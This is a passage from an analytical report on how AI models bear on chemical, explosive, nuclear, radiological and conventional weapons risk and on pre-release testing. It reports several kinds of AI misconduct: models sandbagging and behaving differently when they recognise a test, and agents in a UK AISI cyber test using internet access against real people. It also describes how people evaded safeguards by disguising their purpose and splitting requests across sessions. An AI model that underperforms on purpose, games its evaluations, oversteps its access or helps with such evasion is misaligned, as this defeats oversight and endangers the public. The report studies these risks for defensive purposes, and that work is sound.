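The experiment also shows that dangerous capabilities can turn up at a small company with an ordinary server, which a rule based on computing power would have missed. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) called the paper a "wake-up call" for drug companies that use AI. The authors withheld details of their approach, the Spiez Laboratory reviewed the text before submission, and according to Ekins the journal's editor and reviewers then cut more. The White House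 and the FBI were among those who got in touch afterwards. In his slides, Ekins still asks whether the work should have been done at all.

### Chemistry agents and automated laboratories

An AI agent is a model that can use tools, such as databases and laboratory equipment, to carry out a series of steps. In 2023 chemists at Carnegie Mellon University connected GPT-4 to laboratory hardware in a system called Coscientist, which planned and ran some well-known reactions with little human help. Such systems could matter for weapons because they might replace some of the skill that a written procedure leaves out.

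*General-Purpose Models for the Chemical Sciences*, which reviews the field as of about 2025, cites evaluations, mostly of biological threats, in which models improved people's troubleshooting and gave them some of the tacit knowledge whose absence had held non-experts back. It also cites work in which language models generated synthesis pathways for an explosive and a nerve agent. The review concludes that specialised equipment, regulated ingredients and practical skill limit the risk for now, but that models are gradually overcoming these barriers. The evidence that the barriers limit the risk is stronger than the evidence that models are overcoming them. Generating a pathway is much easier than making the substance, and there appears to be no public trial in chemistry comparable to the Active Site study of novices in a biology laboratory.

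Automated laboratories are mainly used for discovery, so they run many small reactions and keep the best. That would help someone find out which conditions work, but it would help much less with making a large quantity, which is the harder part of producing a chemical weapon. Where customers send their experiments to a shared facility, the operator sees every order and could check customers much as DNA suppliers do.

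Some officials are more worried than the published research justifies. At a conference on chemical weapons in London in October 2026, Cassandra Simmons-Brown, an acting US deputy assistant secretary of war, said that "super intelligent systems", automated chemistry, 3D printing and drones were together rapidly lowering the barriers to acquiring and using such weapons (The St Kitts Nevis Observer, *International Experts Convene In London To Tackle Evolving Chemical Weapons Threats*). She may have had classified evidence, but she offered none in public. The scientific advisers of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the body that enforces the global ban, set up a working group on AI, with one subgroup on prediction, synthesis and production. One of the group's questions was what people can do now that they could not do before, according to its slides (OPCW, 2026).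 Companies would do well to ask the same question, because a model can score highly on a chemistry exam without enabling people to do anything new.

*Censoring chemical data to mitigate dual use risk* considers one possible safeguard, which is to limit what programs that predict the properties of chemicals learn. This may help, but leaving known weapons out of the training data would not be enough, since the 2022 program generated VX even though VX was not in its data.

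### What the Chemical Weapons Convention covers

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997 and has 193 member states, defines chemical weapons by their purpose. It counts any toxic chemical or precursor as a weapon unless the holder intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry, medicine or protection against chemical weapons, and has it in a type and quantity that fit that purpose. For example, a water-treatment plant can legally hold chlorine, but putting it in a bomb is illegal. The same rule covers new molecules proposed by an AI model, so the treaty already bans their use as weapons and doesn't need to be amended.

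Routine inspections, by contrast, focus mainly on chemicals in the Convention's three lists, called schedules. The lists cover chemicals that states have used as weapons or that are useful for making them. States must declare plants that handle more than certain amounts of these chemicals, and OPCW inspectors visit those plants. The inspectors can also visit some plants that make unlisted organic chemicals in bulk.

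Recent poisonings show the gap between what the Chemical Weapons Convention prohibits and what its lists name. Russian operatives used a Novichok nerve agent in England in 2018. The Convention already prohibited that, but member states added the Novichok family to the lists only afterwards, with effect from 2020. The Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties* repeats that Britain considers it highly likely that Russia killed the opposition leader Alexei Navalny in 2024 with epibatidine, a toxin that is not on the lists.

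AI could widen this gap, though the figure of 40,000 overstates by how much. The schedules cover whole families of chemicals, so they probably already included some of the molecules from the 2022 experiment. New listings are unlikely to keep pace with the rest, because member states took about two years to list the Novichoks after an attack, and a program can generate thousands of candidates in an afternoon. Listing every worrying candidate would also publish a catalogue of possible poisons. Britain has asked members to update the inspection system for new technology, including through a review conference in 2028, according to the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council*.

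The Convention's inspection system covers materials and chemical plants, so an AI company does not have to declare a file of molecular designs, and inspectors will not examine its servers. However, member states must make the Convention's prohibitions part of their criminal law, and those prohibitions depend on intent. A company that asks its own model for toxic molecules as a safety test should therefore record the reason and the approval beforehand, and control who can see the results.

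### Explosives

On 19 April 1995, a truck bomb in Oklahoma City killed 168 people, twelve times as many as the Tokyo subway attack had killed a month earlier. The two men convicted of the bombing had neither a research team nor a chemical plant. Conventional explosives are easier to make than any other weapon in this field, because instructions have circulated for decades and many of the ingredients have everyday uses. The harm from one attack is limited, however, because an explosion happens only once and in one place.

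The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Each eventually supplied information that could help someone plan an attack with explosives or on the electricity grid, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026).

The test shows that safeguards on popular products failed against determined investigators in spring 2026. It does not measure uplift. The investigators also drew on outside sources and their own experience, and IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) reported that they did not compare the chatbots with an ordinary internet search. Anthropic objected to the lack of a comparison, and the GAO agreed that a controlled one would be useful. OpenAI later gave its newer GPT-6 Astra model the requests that had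 produced 325 of the responses, and said that the model generally refused more often. Nobody outside the company has verified this. Senator Maggie Hassan, who requested the investigation, plans hearings on AI risks in the new Congress, according to WFTV's *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (2026).

For the other report, Antonia Juelich of the University of Cambridge conducted 57 interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram, the jihadist movement in north-east Nigeria. They told her that both of the movement's factions had used commercial AI models to plan attacks, solve problems with weapons, organise logistics and help design bombs. Some described dedicated teams of five to 20 people who queried the models, and said that foreign Islamic State operatives had trained them from about 2023, according to ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups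 Use AI as a Battle Consultant*.

ASIS International takes this as a sign of uplift, but Juelich is more careful. Premium Times' *Boko Haram used ChatGPT, other AI tools to plan attacks, build bombs* reports that her study contains no forensic evidence or platform records and cannot determine whether AI improved the group's capabilities. The study does record that former members believed AI had improved them. Boko Haram had also been making bombs for years before chatbots existed, so the group already had plenty of experience. Still, the interviews are good evidence that an organised group found these tools worth paying for and assigning staff to. Most of the use dates from 2024, and AI companies say their safeguards have improved since. The companies could help settle whether AI improved the group's capabilities by searching their records for the accounts involved.

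Nothing in the study suggests that the group has moved beyond conventional weapons. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* notes that the group's use of AI remains conventional, although some former members were open to weapons that could cause mass casualties. This fits the forecast in CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* that AI's effect on terrorism will be "cumulative rather than revolutionary".

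A company whose thresholds concern catastrophes can easily overlook cumulative harm. If a model contributed to ten extra bombings a year that each killed five people, 50 people would die annually and the model might never cross a threshold. Companies therefore have to apply refusals and account monitoring to explosives regardless of the catastrophe test results. These measures will achieve less if a competitor's model answers the same question. ASIS International cites tests by the group Tech Against Terrorism in which models refused only 57% of prompts drawn from real terrorism cases.

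Governments can also control the materials, which works wherever the instructions come from. The European Union restricts sales of explosives precursors to the public and requires sellers to report suspicious purchases. The US Congress allowed the main federal programme for securing dangerous chemicals at industrial sites to lapse in July 2023.

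## Judging the danger in nuclear physics and weapons engineering

Control of materials matters even more for nuclear weapons than for explosives. The United States spent about $1.9 billion on the Manhattan Project, its wartime programme to build an atomic bomb, and more than four-fifths of that went to the plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford that produced enriched uranium and plutonium. Los Alamos, where the physicists designed the bombs, received about 4%. A design is useless without fissile material, meaning uranium or plutonium that can sustain a nuclear explosion. Making it takes reactors or thousands of centrifuges, and years of work that is hard to hide from satellites and inspectors. As far as anyone knows, no group outside a government has made any.

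Even in the 1940s, designing a bomb was a smaller problem than producing the fissile material, and design soon became easier. In the 1960s the Livermore weapons laboratory in California asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from public sources. Within three years they had a design that the laboratory considered credible. Libya later bought bomb drawings and centrifuge parts from the smuggling network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan, but it had not enriched a useful amount of uranium when it gave up its weapons program in 2003.

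A model that taught bomb physics to a small group would therefore remove an obstacle that has rarely been decisive. The exception would be a group that had stolen fissile material or received it from a state, which is a good reason for models to keep refusing questions about bomb design. A state that already has the material and facilities could gain much more from a model, because faster calculation would help engineers trying to fit a warhead on a missile or keep old warheads reliable. But such a state also has its own physicists, so a company would learn little by testing its model on questions that any of them could answer.

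### Radiological devices

A radiological device spreads radioactive material, for example with ordinary explosives in a "dirty bomb". It causes no nuclear explosion and requires neither fissile material nor much knowledge of physics. The main obstacle is getting hold of a strong radioactive source. Hospitals use such sources to treat cancer, and industrial firms use them to inspect welds and sterilise equipment. In 1987 scavengers in the Brazilian city of Goiânia took one from an abandoned clinic and sold it for scrap. The people who handled it did not know what it was. Four people died, and the authorities screened more than 100,000 people.

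Advice from a model would add little to an attack of this kind. It might help a thief choose a target, but guards, alarms and licensing checks work whether or not the thief has had that help. The US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the country's nuclear stockpile, also helps hospitals replace some of their sources with X-ray machines, which contain nothing radioactive to steal. Replacing these sources probably reduces the danger more than any filter on a chatbot would.

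### The classifier that Anthropic built with NNSA

A company can hire virologists to judge whether a model's answer about a virus is dangerous, but it cannot do the same for nuclear weapons because secrecy law covers most of the knowledge needed. An employee without a security clearance cannot check whether an answer is right, and even a well-written exam question might reveal secret information.

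Anthropic therefore asked NNSA for help. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), NNSA's experts began red-teaming Claude 3 Sonnet (trying to make it misbehave) in a top-secret environment in April 2024. After a year, Anthropic reports, NNSA gave the company a list of indicators that separate worrying conversations about weapons development from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. NNSA prepared the list at a classification level that allowed Anthropic's staff to use it, and the staff turned it into a classifier.

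NNSA and Anthropic then tested the classifier. They used invented conversations because NNSA could not share its secrets and Anthropic wanted to protect its customers' privacy. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports more than 300 test prompts. NNSA checked the classifier's labels, Anthropic refined the classifier, and they repeated the process.

Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reported the headline result in August 2025, which was 96% accuracy. Anthropic gave more detail. The classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and wrongly flagged none of the harmless ones, and it labelled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. Together these figures reveal the make-up of the test. If *h* is the share of prompts that were harmful, then:

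- 96.2 = 94.8 × *h* + 100 × (1 − *h*)
- *h* = (100 − 96.2) / (100 − 94.8) ≈ 0.73

Nearly three-quarters of the 300 test prompts were harmful, which left only about 80 harmless ones. No false alarms in 80 prompts is a good result, but it is consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 4%.

The false-alarm rate matters because almost everyone who asks about nuclear subjects is harmless. Suppose customers have a million such conversations and 100 are dangerous. The classifier would catch about 95 of those. If its false-alarm rate were 1%, it would also flag about 10,000 harmless conversations, and someone would have to find the 95 dangerous ones among them.

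Anthropic ran the classifier on a percentage of real traffic. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, the classifier wrongly flagged people who were only discussing the news. A second system that reviews several flagged conversations together identified these as harmless. The classifier also caught some of Anthropic's red-teamers, who did not know it was running. These results are encouraging, but Anthropic does not appear to have published accuracy figures for real conversations. It is also unclear how well the classifier detects users who hide their purpose, since the test prompts were based on NNSA's examples.

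Anthropic said it would share the approach with other companies through the Frontier Model Forum. Any company that adopts it will need a working relationship with the government. In 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to allow certain military uses of its models, and Anthropic sued, according to Antena 3's *Anunțuri de angajare de la OpenAI și Anthropic provoacă îngrijorare*, which relayed BBC reporting. It is not publicly clear whether President Trump's order to federal agencies to stop working with the company interrupted NNSA's testing, but a safety test that only one agency can perform should not depend on a contract dispute.

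### Google DeepMind's search for nuclear experts

Wilkins (2026), in *Google's DeepMind Quietly Hiring Nuclear Physicists*, reported on 20 October that the company was recruiting physicists and nuclear engineers. The job is in a team that works on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive risks, and involves evaluating how far frontier models might assist the spread of nuclear weapons. The passages Wilkins quotes from the company's notice support a narrower reading than his suggestion that the listing might reveal a lot about the future big technology companies have in mind. Google wanted experience of working with a US government laboratory and offered $174,000 to $252,000 a year.

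By October 2025, Google DeepMind had already advertised a two-year post for a nuclear engineer to create radiological and nuclear safety evaluations, a task it compared to writing exams.

In the newer notice, Google preferred candidates who could build tests from "dual use science proxies for weapons topics", so that it could show the tests were unclassified. A proxy is a harmless problem that calls for similar skills. For example, astrophysicists who simulate exploding stars use some of the same branches of physics as weapons designers. A company can run such tests without waiting for anyone's clearance. The results will show whether its model is getting better at the neighbouring science, but only someone with access to weapons secrets can tell the company whether that improvement would help with a weapon.

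Some outsiders object to this kind of work altogether. Antena 3 reported that when Anthropic advertised for an expert on chemical weapons and explosives who also knew about dirty bombs, the technology researcher Stephanie Hare asked whether it was ever safe to let AI systems handle such information, and noted that no treaty covers the practice. Her concern is reasonable if the experts' knowledge ends up in the model's training data. It applies less to an expert who writes test questions for the model and grades its answers, if the company stores both securely and keeps them out of training. *Anthropic safety hiring targets nuclear and bio harm* (Constantin, 2026) described a further round of hiring that July.

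### Software for conventional weapons

The clearest public evidence that AI contributes to weapons work concerns ordinary engineering. According to Anthropic, the cell in northern Yemen that used Claude in place of software engineers was working on a guided rocket, a ballistic missile with an intended range of more than 2,000 kilometres, and a family of missiles that included a hypersonic glider. Its members ran several copies of the model at once, using one to write guidance code, another to do research and a third to review the code.

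Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the cell's requests but not all, because the members disguised their purpose and split the work across sessions. Within hours of an apparently failed test of the guided rocket, they asked Claude what had gone wrong. Anthropic has no evidence that they fielded a working weapon. It banned their accounts, but by then they had built simulation software that runs without Claude.

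Anthropic described three other cases in which people used Claude to build software for weapons or targeting. The actor it linked to a Chinese defence manufacturer had Claude write both the proposal for the anti-torpedo system and parts of its fire-control software. A small team of Russian freelancers began work in May 2026 on a swarm of attack drones that could choose targets, including people, and detonate without a human decision. They had loaded some of the code onto real circuit boards. A Chinese researcher whom Anthropic linked to military institutions built about 16 software modules for jamming radar and suppressing air defences, and partway through the project set the default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan. The researcher also ran another model on a private network, where no American company could switch it off.

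In another case, an employee of a Moscow design bureau used Claude to find intermediaries and draft paperwork for goods that European export controls kept from Russia. Anthropic noted that each request looked mundane by itself. The drone team was similarly hard to spot because it used eight of its nine accounts only for ordinary freelance work.

All these accounts come from Anthropic, which chose the cases because they were notable and has an interest in showing that its monitoring works. The report does not establish how often such misuse happens or how much time the model saved anyone.

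Even so, engineering labour may be the first thing weapons makers really gain from AI. A programmer can run code in a simulation within minutes, give the errors back to the model and try again, whereas a novice in a biology laboratory may wait days to learn that an experiment has failed and may never learn why. Models are already good at writing software because companies train them heavily for it. Drone parts are cheap and widely sold. The people in Anthropic's cases already had the hardware and some expertise, and mainly lacked engineers.

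The time a coding model saves depends on how much of a project is software, so the same model could help a drone workshop a great deal and a new nuclear programme very little. Suppose a drone project spends half its time on software, and a model makes that half five times as fast. The project then takes 50 + 10 = 60% of its original time. If software is only a twentieth of the work, as it might be for a country building its first enrichment plant, the same model reduces the total to 95 + 1 = 96%. These proportions are invented for illustration.

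Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) tested how well five models could write software to steer a simulated drone into a vehicle, using the drone's camera and a few basic sensors. Four of the models were Anthropic's, and the fifth, Kimi K3, is an open-weight model from China. Each model made five attempts at each of nine difficulty levels, with 12 launches per attempt. After each launch, the model received the result and could change its code.

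| Model | Parked, brightly coloured car | Car at road speed | All nine levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 80% | 47% | 20% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 70% | 20% | 13% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 53% | 17% | 10% |
| Kimi K3 | 15% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5% | 0% | 0.7% |

These hit rates are less precise than they look. The 12 launches in each attempt used successive versions of the same software, so each model's 540 launches provide much less evidence than 540 independent ones would. Still, the differences between the strongest and weakest models are too large to dismiss. Almost nothing worked against vehicles that were camouflaged, evasive or surrounded by decoys. In another test, where the drone had to navigate despite deliberate GPS interference, every model did badly once the interference became subtle.

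Opus 5 did better than Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from the public because of its hacking ability. A company could therefore restrict the wrong model if it assumes that its most restricted model is the most dangerous in every field.

No human engineers took these tests, so the results don't measure how much a model would help a real team. Anthropic regards them as a lower limit on what the models can do, because the models worked without the internet or a human partner. That is plausible for software, but for a finished weapon the results could overstate the models' ability, since real cameras, weather and manufacturing faults are harder to deal with than simulated ones. Anthropic accepts that nothing replaces testing on hardware, and that materials and manufacturing equipment will remain an important constraint for now.

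### A state laboratory with every resource

NNSA's own work gives some idea of the most that AI can currently do for weapons engineers. In June, NNSA (2026) announced Aires Tide, an experimental flight-test vehicle that its laboratories had designed with AI and supercomputers and made by industrial 3D printing. Scientists dropped it twice in May from 32,000 feet over a US Army proving ground in Utah, and NNSA called both tests successful. It claimed that the vehicle was "15 times cheaper and seven times faster" to develop than with traditional manufacturing.

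The project was the first demonstration of the Genesis Mission, a government programme that President Trump launched on 24 November 2025 to link AI with the national laboratories' supercomputers. If work began no earlier than that date, the vehicle went from first design to first flight in at most about six months. At a seventh of that speed, it would have taken about three and a half years.

That would be a remarkable saving, but the announcement gives no costs or dates for either method, and it does not separate AI's contribution from that of 3D printing or the project's high priority. NNSA also has an interest in reporting a success. A vehicle that can be dropped from an aircraft is much simpler than a nuclear warhead, and faster design does nothing to produce fissile material.

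A small group could not expect a similar saving. NNSA had two of the world's most powerful computers, a military test range, and engineers who could recognise a bad design before anyone built it. Other nuclear-armed states have some of these advantages and might shorten their work on missiles and other delivery vehicles in the same way. Companies should consider this when they judge customers in those states, even if the companies' models add nothing to what the states know about bombs.

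### Physics that could shift a military balance

Some advances, such as better sensors, could upset the balance between countries without being weapons. A nuclear-armed country can stay calm in a crisis partly because an enemy cannot find its missile submarines. If new sensors made the submarines easy to track, that country might fear losing them in a surprise attack and be quicker to launch their missiles. Tracking them is difficult, however, because a submarine's magnetic disturbance weakens with roughly the cube of distance, so a detector has to be about eight times as sensitive to work at twice the range. AI might pick fainter signals out of the noise, but an AI breakthrough in finding submarines is conjecture. Anthropic mentions undersea and space sensing only as fields where models could matter if they become more innovative researchers.

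There is much better evidence that AI models can analyse information people have already collected. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos Preview's guesses of where photographs were taken had a median error of 37 kilometres. The best players of an online geography game had a median error of 151 kilometres in an earlier study, which used different pictures. An intelligence service could use this ability now, without any new physics.

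New materials could make aircraft harder to detect or help missiles survive extreme heat. In 2023 Google DeepMind predicted 2.2 million new crystal structures, but two materials scientists who examined a sample found little that was new, credible and useful. Some of the materials may prove valuable, but a military advantage from them is still conjecture.

Directed-energy weapons use lasers or microwaves to damage a target. Several countries already have them, mainly for use against drones. In the third Chinese case in Anthropic's report, a three-person team used Claude to collect public information on an American-style microwave weapon and its suppliers, days after details of such a weapon had become public. The case is good evidence that a rival wants to understand and counter these weapons and that AI can speed up research on them, but it provides no evidence that AI has improved one.

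AI companies are openly working on fusion. Google DeepMind's partners include builders of fusion reactors, and Google's *Research Scientist, Fusion, DeepMind (Fixed Term Contract)* (2026) is a job advertisement for a plasma specialist, preferably one who knows reactors that confine their fuel with magnets. A power station of this kind is not a weapon, and any effect on military strength would probably come slowly, through cheaper energy. But its neutrons could in principle produce fissile material, so inspectors would want access. Laser-driven fusion is closer to weapons physics, and US weapons laboratories use it to study conditions inside a nuclear explosion. A company that sells help with fusion will sometimes find it hard to tell whether a customer is working on energy or weapons.

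The evidence is strongest for simulation, because governments already depend on it. The United States last exploded a nuclear weapon in 1992 and now uses supercomputers, experiments and data from more than 1,000 past tests to judge whether its warheads still work. Homeland Security Newswire's *Three National Security Laboratories, One AI Model* reports that the Sandia, Los Alamos and Livermore laboratories have trained a prototype language model together, each keeping its own data and sharing only the model's parameters. The researchers still want to make sure that the model cannot reproduce its training data. If it can, someone who steals the model might also get the secrets in that data.

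Siva Rajamanickam, who leads the project, said that commercial models "often fall short" on questions relevant to NNSA's mission, partly because they lack the laboratories' data. This is mildly reassuring, but NNSA's mission is much wider than bomb design, so a model could fail most of NNSA's questions and still answer a few dangerous ones.

Countries with a long history of nuclear testing will probably gain most from better simulation, because they have test results to check it against. A newcomer might one day trust an AI simulation enough to build a weapon without a test explosion. That is also conjecture, but it would be a serious change because a test is one of the hardest parts of a nuclear programme to hide.

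### How much testing each field gets

Companies test for biological danger far more than for anything in nuclear physics or weapons engineering. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework set thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, but listed nuclear and radiological risk only as an area for further research. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 a month later, it published the results of several biological tests. It ran no nuclear or radiological tests of its own and relied on the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA). Google DeepMind has formed more than 15 partnerships on biological risk in a year and combines expert red-teaming with controlled studies, according to The AZB's *Google DeepMind Launches AI Bioresilience Program*. DeepMind does not appear to have published anything comparable on nuclear risk.

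Part of this imbalance is sensible, because an engineered epidemic could spread from a small laboratory, while a bomb still requires fissile material. Testing of AI models for nuclear risks also looks less extensive than it is, because NNSA does not publish what its experts found when they questioned Claude.

The imbalance is harder to defend for conventional weapons, where Anthropic has already found people using its models. Companies can test for this without security clearances, since simulating a drone is legal and cheap. Anthropic introduced new classifiers for weapons development and high-yield explosives in 2026, but acknowledges they will be imperfect because the underlying engineering has so many civilian uses, such as drones that follow cars for film crews.

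There appears to be no public test for advances in sensing, materials or directed energy, and Anthropic describes developing such tests as future work. An inexpensive start would be to ask specialists in each field which discovery would worry them most, and to check each new model for progress towards it.

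## Testing a model before release

Before testing whether a new model is dangerous, a company should write down who might misuse it and what they would be trying to do. Each description should be specific enough to test against, such as "a group with trained chemists and money but no working plant" rather than "malicious actors". *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) proposes sorting potential misusers into types before a developer releases an open-weight model.

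The next step is to find out where those people fail today. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) advises testers to study historical attempts and consider what new technology makes possible. Aum Shinrikyo, for example, knew which agent it wanted but failed at production. For each obstacle, the company then builds a harmless task that requires the same skill, tests the model on it, and repeats the test on later versions.

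Existing tests often consist of biology questions because these are easy to write and mark. A company that starts with them will learn a lot about what its model knows but little about whether that knowledge would help someone overcome an obstacle to causing harm.

ABC-Bench is a good example of how to build stand-in tasks. Its three computer-based tasks each correspond to a step towards obtaining a dangerous piece of DNA. Two are routine work in molecular biology, and the third concerns the screening of DNA orders. A program marks the results, so testers can run the tasks many times and get consistent scores. To see how hard the tasks were, the team paid biologists with a doctorate or similar experience $200 for each one they finished, with a limit of five hours. The comparison is based on 34 attempts, so the fees came to about $7,000.

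All the models tested did better than the median expert on all three tasks. The experts are a weak comparison, though, because they averaged only 20% to 33% and had to be good at programming as well as biology. A biologist who cannot finish in the five hours allowed might finish in a week, and a real attacker would have that much time.

A stand-in task is useful only if success at it predicts success at the real step. Most stand-ins are never checked for this in a laboratory, but Liu and colleagues checked one of theirs. An older OpenAI model wrote the instructions for a robot that handles small amounts of liquid, and the robot assembled harmless DNA correctly in all three attempts.

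### Four kinds of test

**Question sets** are the cheapest type of test. Specialists may need months to write good questions, but a company can then run them on each new version of a model within hours. The results show what a model knows and whether it has improved. They can mislead because the test supplies the question, because the answers may have leaked into the training data, and because a model can sometimes guess the answer from the wording. The second version of SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test has fewer such shortcuts. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on both versions, so shortcuts probably do not explain its result.

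**Agent tasks** give the model tools and a whole job to do. They take more work to build because each one needs working software, and a single run can take hours. They show whether a model can carry out a series of steps, but the final score can be too high or too low. *BioAgent Bench* (2026) reports that agents usually complete standard analyses of biological data, but choose files carelessly and barely check their inputs, which could ruin a less familiar job. An agent can also score zero because it saved its results in the wrong format, a mistake a human partner would fix in a minute. Someone therefore has to read the records of the attempts. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher who studies agent testing, says in the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) that testers who check only the final answer can miss a huge mistake on the way to it.

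**Expert red-teaming** takes days or weeks of specialists' time. It can uncover dangers that nobody thought to write a question about, but the result depends on who the specialists are and what they try. OpenAI invited two experts in pandemic science to look for new biological threats using a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards. They found the model weak at this, according to the company's system card (the report a developer publishes with a model), quoted in Turner's *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). But they were told to use short, open-ended prompts, as a non-specialist might, so the exercise reveals little about what a virologist could achieve by supplying the ideas and asking the model to develop them. Anthropic has criticised single-prompt tests because a model may refuse at first and then give harmful help later in the conversation, according to Business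 Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*.

**Human uplift trials** compare people who have the model with people who do not, so they come closest to measuring how much the model would help someone cause harm. But they are slow. Active Site's trial of novices took up to about 24,000 hours of participants' time, and companies had replaced the tested models by the time the results came out. Even at that size, the trial could have missed a moderate effect.

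Anthropic ran a smaller exercise with specialists for Claude Mythos 5.2, and the blogger thezvi quotes the results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. The two scenarios, one about phages and one about rare-earth metals, each had 16 participants and a limit of 16 hours. Graders estimated that work done with Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without the model, compared with 8.4 days for work done with an earlier model, Opus 5.5. No report so far has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

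If the graders are right, the model let participants do three weeks' work in two days, but the work was not yet good enough to carry out. The three-week figure is an estimate, not a measurement of people working without the model. Most participants also said they could not have finished in time without it, but this is weak evidence, because people in Active Site's trial who had no access to models became increasingly convinced that models would have helped them.

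No company can run a large trial for every version of a model. A reasonable schedule would be to run question sets and agent tasks on every version, bring in red-teamers for each major release, and organise an uplift trial about once a year, or sooner if the simpler tests show a jump in capability. A company should also retest when it changes only the safeguards or the tools, since either can change what a customer can do.

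### Elicitation and models without safeguards

Elicitation is the use of tools, prompting or further training by testers to draw out the most a model can do. A test with little elicitation can easily underestimate a model, because customers will have months to find better ways to use it. The model did better in the laboratory check of ABC-Bench than it had in simulation. The team thinks this is because a person in the laboratory kept running the model's instructions and sending back the error messages until the instructions worked, whereas in simulation the model did not always check its own work.

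Small differences in how a test is set up also affect scores. On 30 October 2026, OpenAI lowered GPT-6 Astra's published score on a specialised biology test from 61.6% to 59.2% because the model had been able to search the web, unlike the models it was compared with, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026).

Refusals can hide much more of a model's capability. On the same day, OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind-6, a biology model for approved organisations. It has the same parameters as GPT-6 Astra but refuses fewer requests. On a test of knowledge relevant to biological weapons, it scored 78.3% and GPT-6 Astra scored 63.3%. Both scores use the model's most common answer from 32 attempts. Because the parameters are identical, the 15-point gap comes from OpenAI's choice about what each version should answer.

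OpenAI also calculated a score for GPT-Rosalind-6 that counts every refusal as a correct answer. The score was 85.0%, above the 80% that the company takes as a sign of "High" capability, its second most serious level. SecureBio instead leaves refused questions out of its scores. An executive who sees a score just under a threshold should ask how the testers counted refusals, because a different method could put the score above it.

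The simplest way to avoid the problem is to test a version without safeguards. Testers also need this version because attackers may find a way around the safeguards or steal the model, and because companies switch some safeguards off for trusted customers. Testers can also compare several versions to find out whether each layer of protection works without the others.

SecureBio's evaluation of GPT-6.2 Astra shows the value of testing a model with some safeguards turned off. With every safeguard in place, as in the public product, the model refused all requests in a test about evading DNA screening. But when SecureBio tested an early version without the separate biological classifiers, the model refused only 2.1% of the requests, whereas earlier models had refused them all. SecureBio reported the problem, and OpenAI supplied a new version that refused every request even without the classifiers.

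A version without safeguards is a serious risk if it leaks, so few people should have access and the company should log everything they do. Testing can also cause harm directly. In August 2026 UK AISI reported that AI agents in one of its cyber tests had used their internet access to act against real people. It paused its highest-risk cyber tests, and AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes tighter limits on internet access and live monitoring of tests. Companies should take similar care with scientific tests. An agent being tested on laboratory work should deal with simulated suppliers, so that it cannot place a real order.

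### When a model recognises a test

Models increasingly detect signs that a conversation is a test, such as an invented company or a suspiciously tidy problem. According to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI reported more signs of this in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. The risk is that a model might behave differently in a test it recognises than it would with a customer.

When a model can detect that it is being tested, reassuring results become less reliable, but alarming ones still hold. This matters because companies rely on reassuring results to justify a release. If a model answers hard questions correctly, it has the ability, whether or not it detected the test. If it answers them badly, it may have held back, which researchers call sandbagging. In tests of safeguards, a dangerous answer is a real failure, but a model that refuses might do so only when it detects signs of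 a test.

GPT-6.2 Astra scored slightly lower than GPT-6 Astra on some biology tests. Ordinary variation could explain such a small drop, and nobody has shown that the model was sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming. Although thezvi worries about sandbagging, thezvi attributes this more to a general concern than to the scores. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as limitations that the company's models may recognize tests more often than the company believes and may have stronger hidden capabilities.

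Testers can check for sandbagging by giving the model a little extra training on similar harmless problems. If its score then jumps, it probably had the ability already. Testers can also make their prompts look like real customers' requests, though disguising a test doesn't always work. ABC-Bench concealed the purpose of its most sensitive task, but the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models still identified the task as dangerous and refused it.

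For each test, a company should report how often its model showed signs of recognising that it was being tested. If the model passed a test but showed these signs in most runs, the pass should be given little weight until the testers have tried again with a more realistic version.

### How many attempts are enough

Suppose that testers give a model a dangerous task 20 times and it fails every time. If its true success rate is *p*, the chance of 20 failures in a row is (1 − *p*)²⁰. The highest rate that would still produce such a run at least 5% of the time is:

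- 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.139

The model's true success rate could therefore be almost 14%. Now suppose that it is really 5%, and that a user also tries 20 times:

- Chance that the user succeeds at least once: 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%
- Chance that the testers saw no success in their own 20 attempts: 0.95²⁰ ≈ 36%

There would be more than a one-in-three chance of a perfect-looking test result for a model that would probably succeed for a persistent user.

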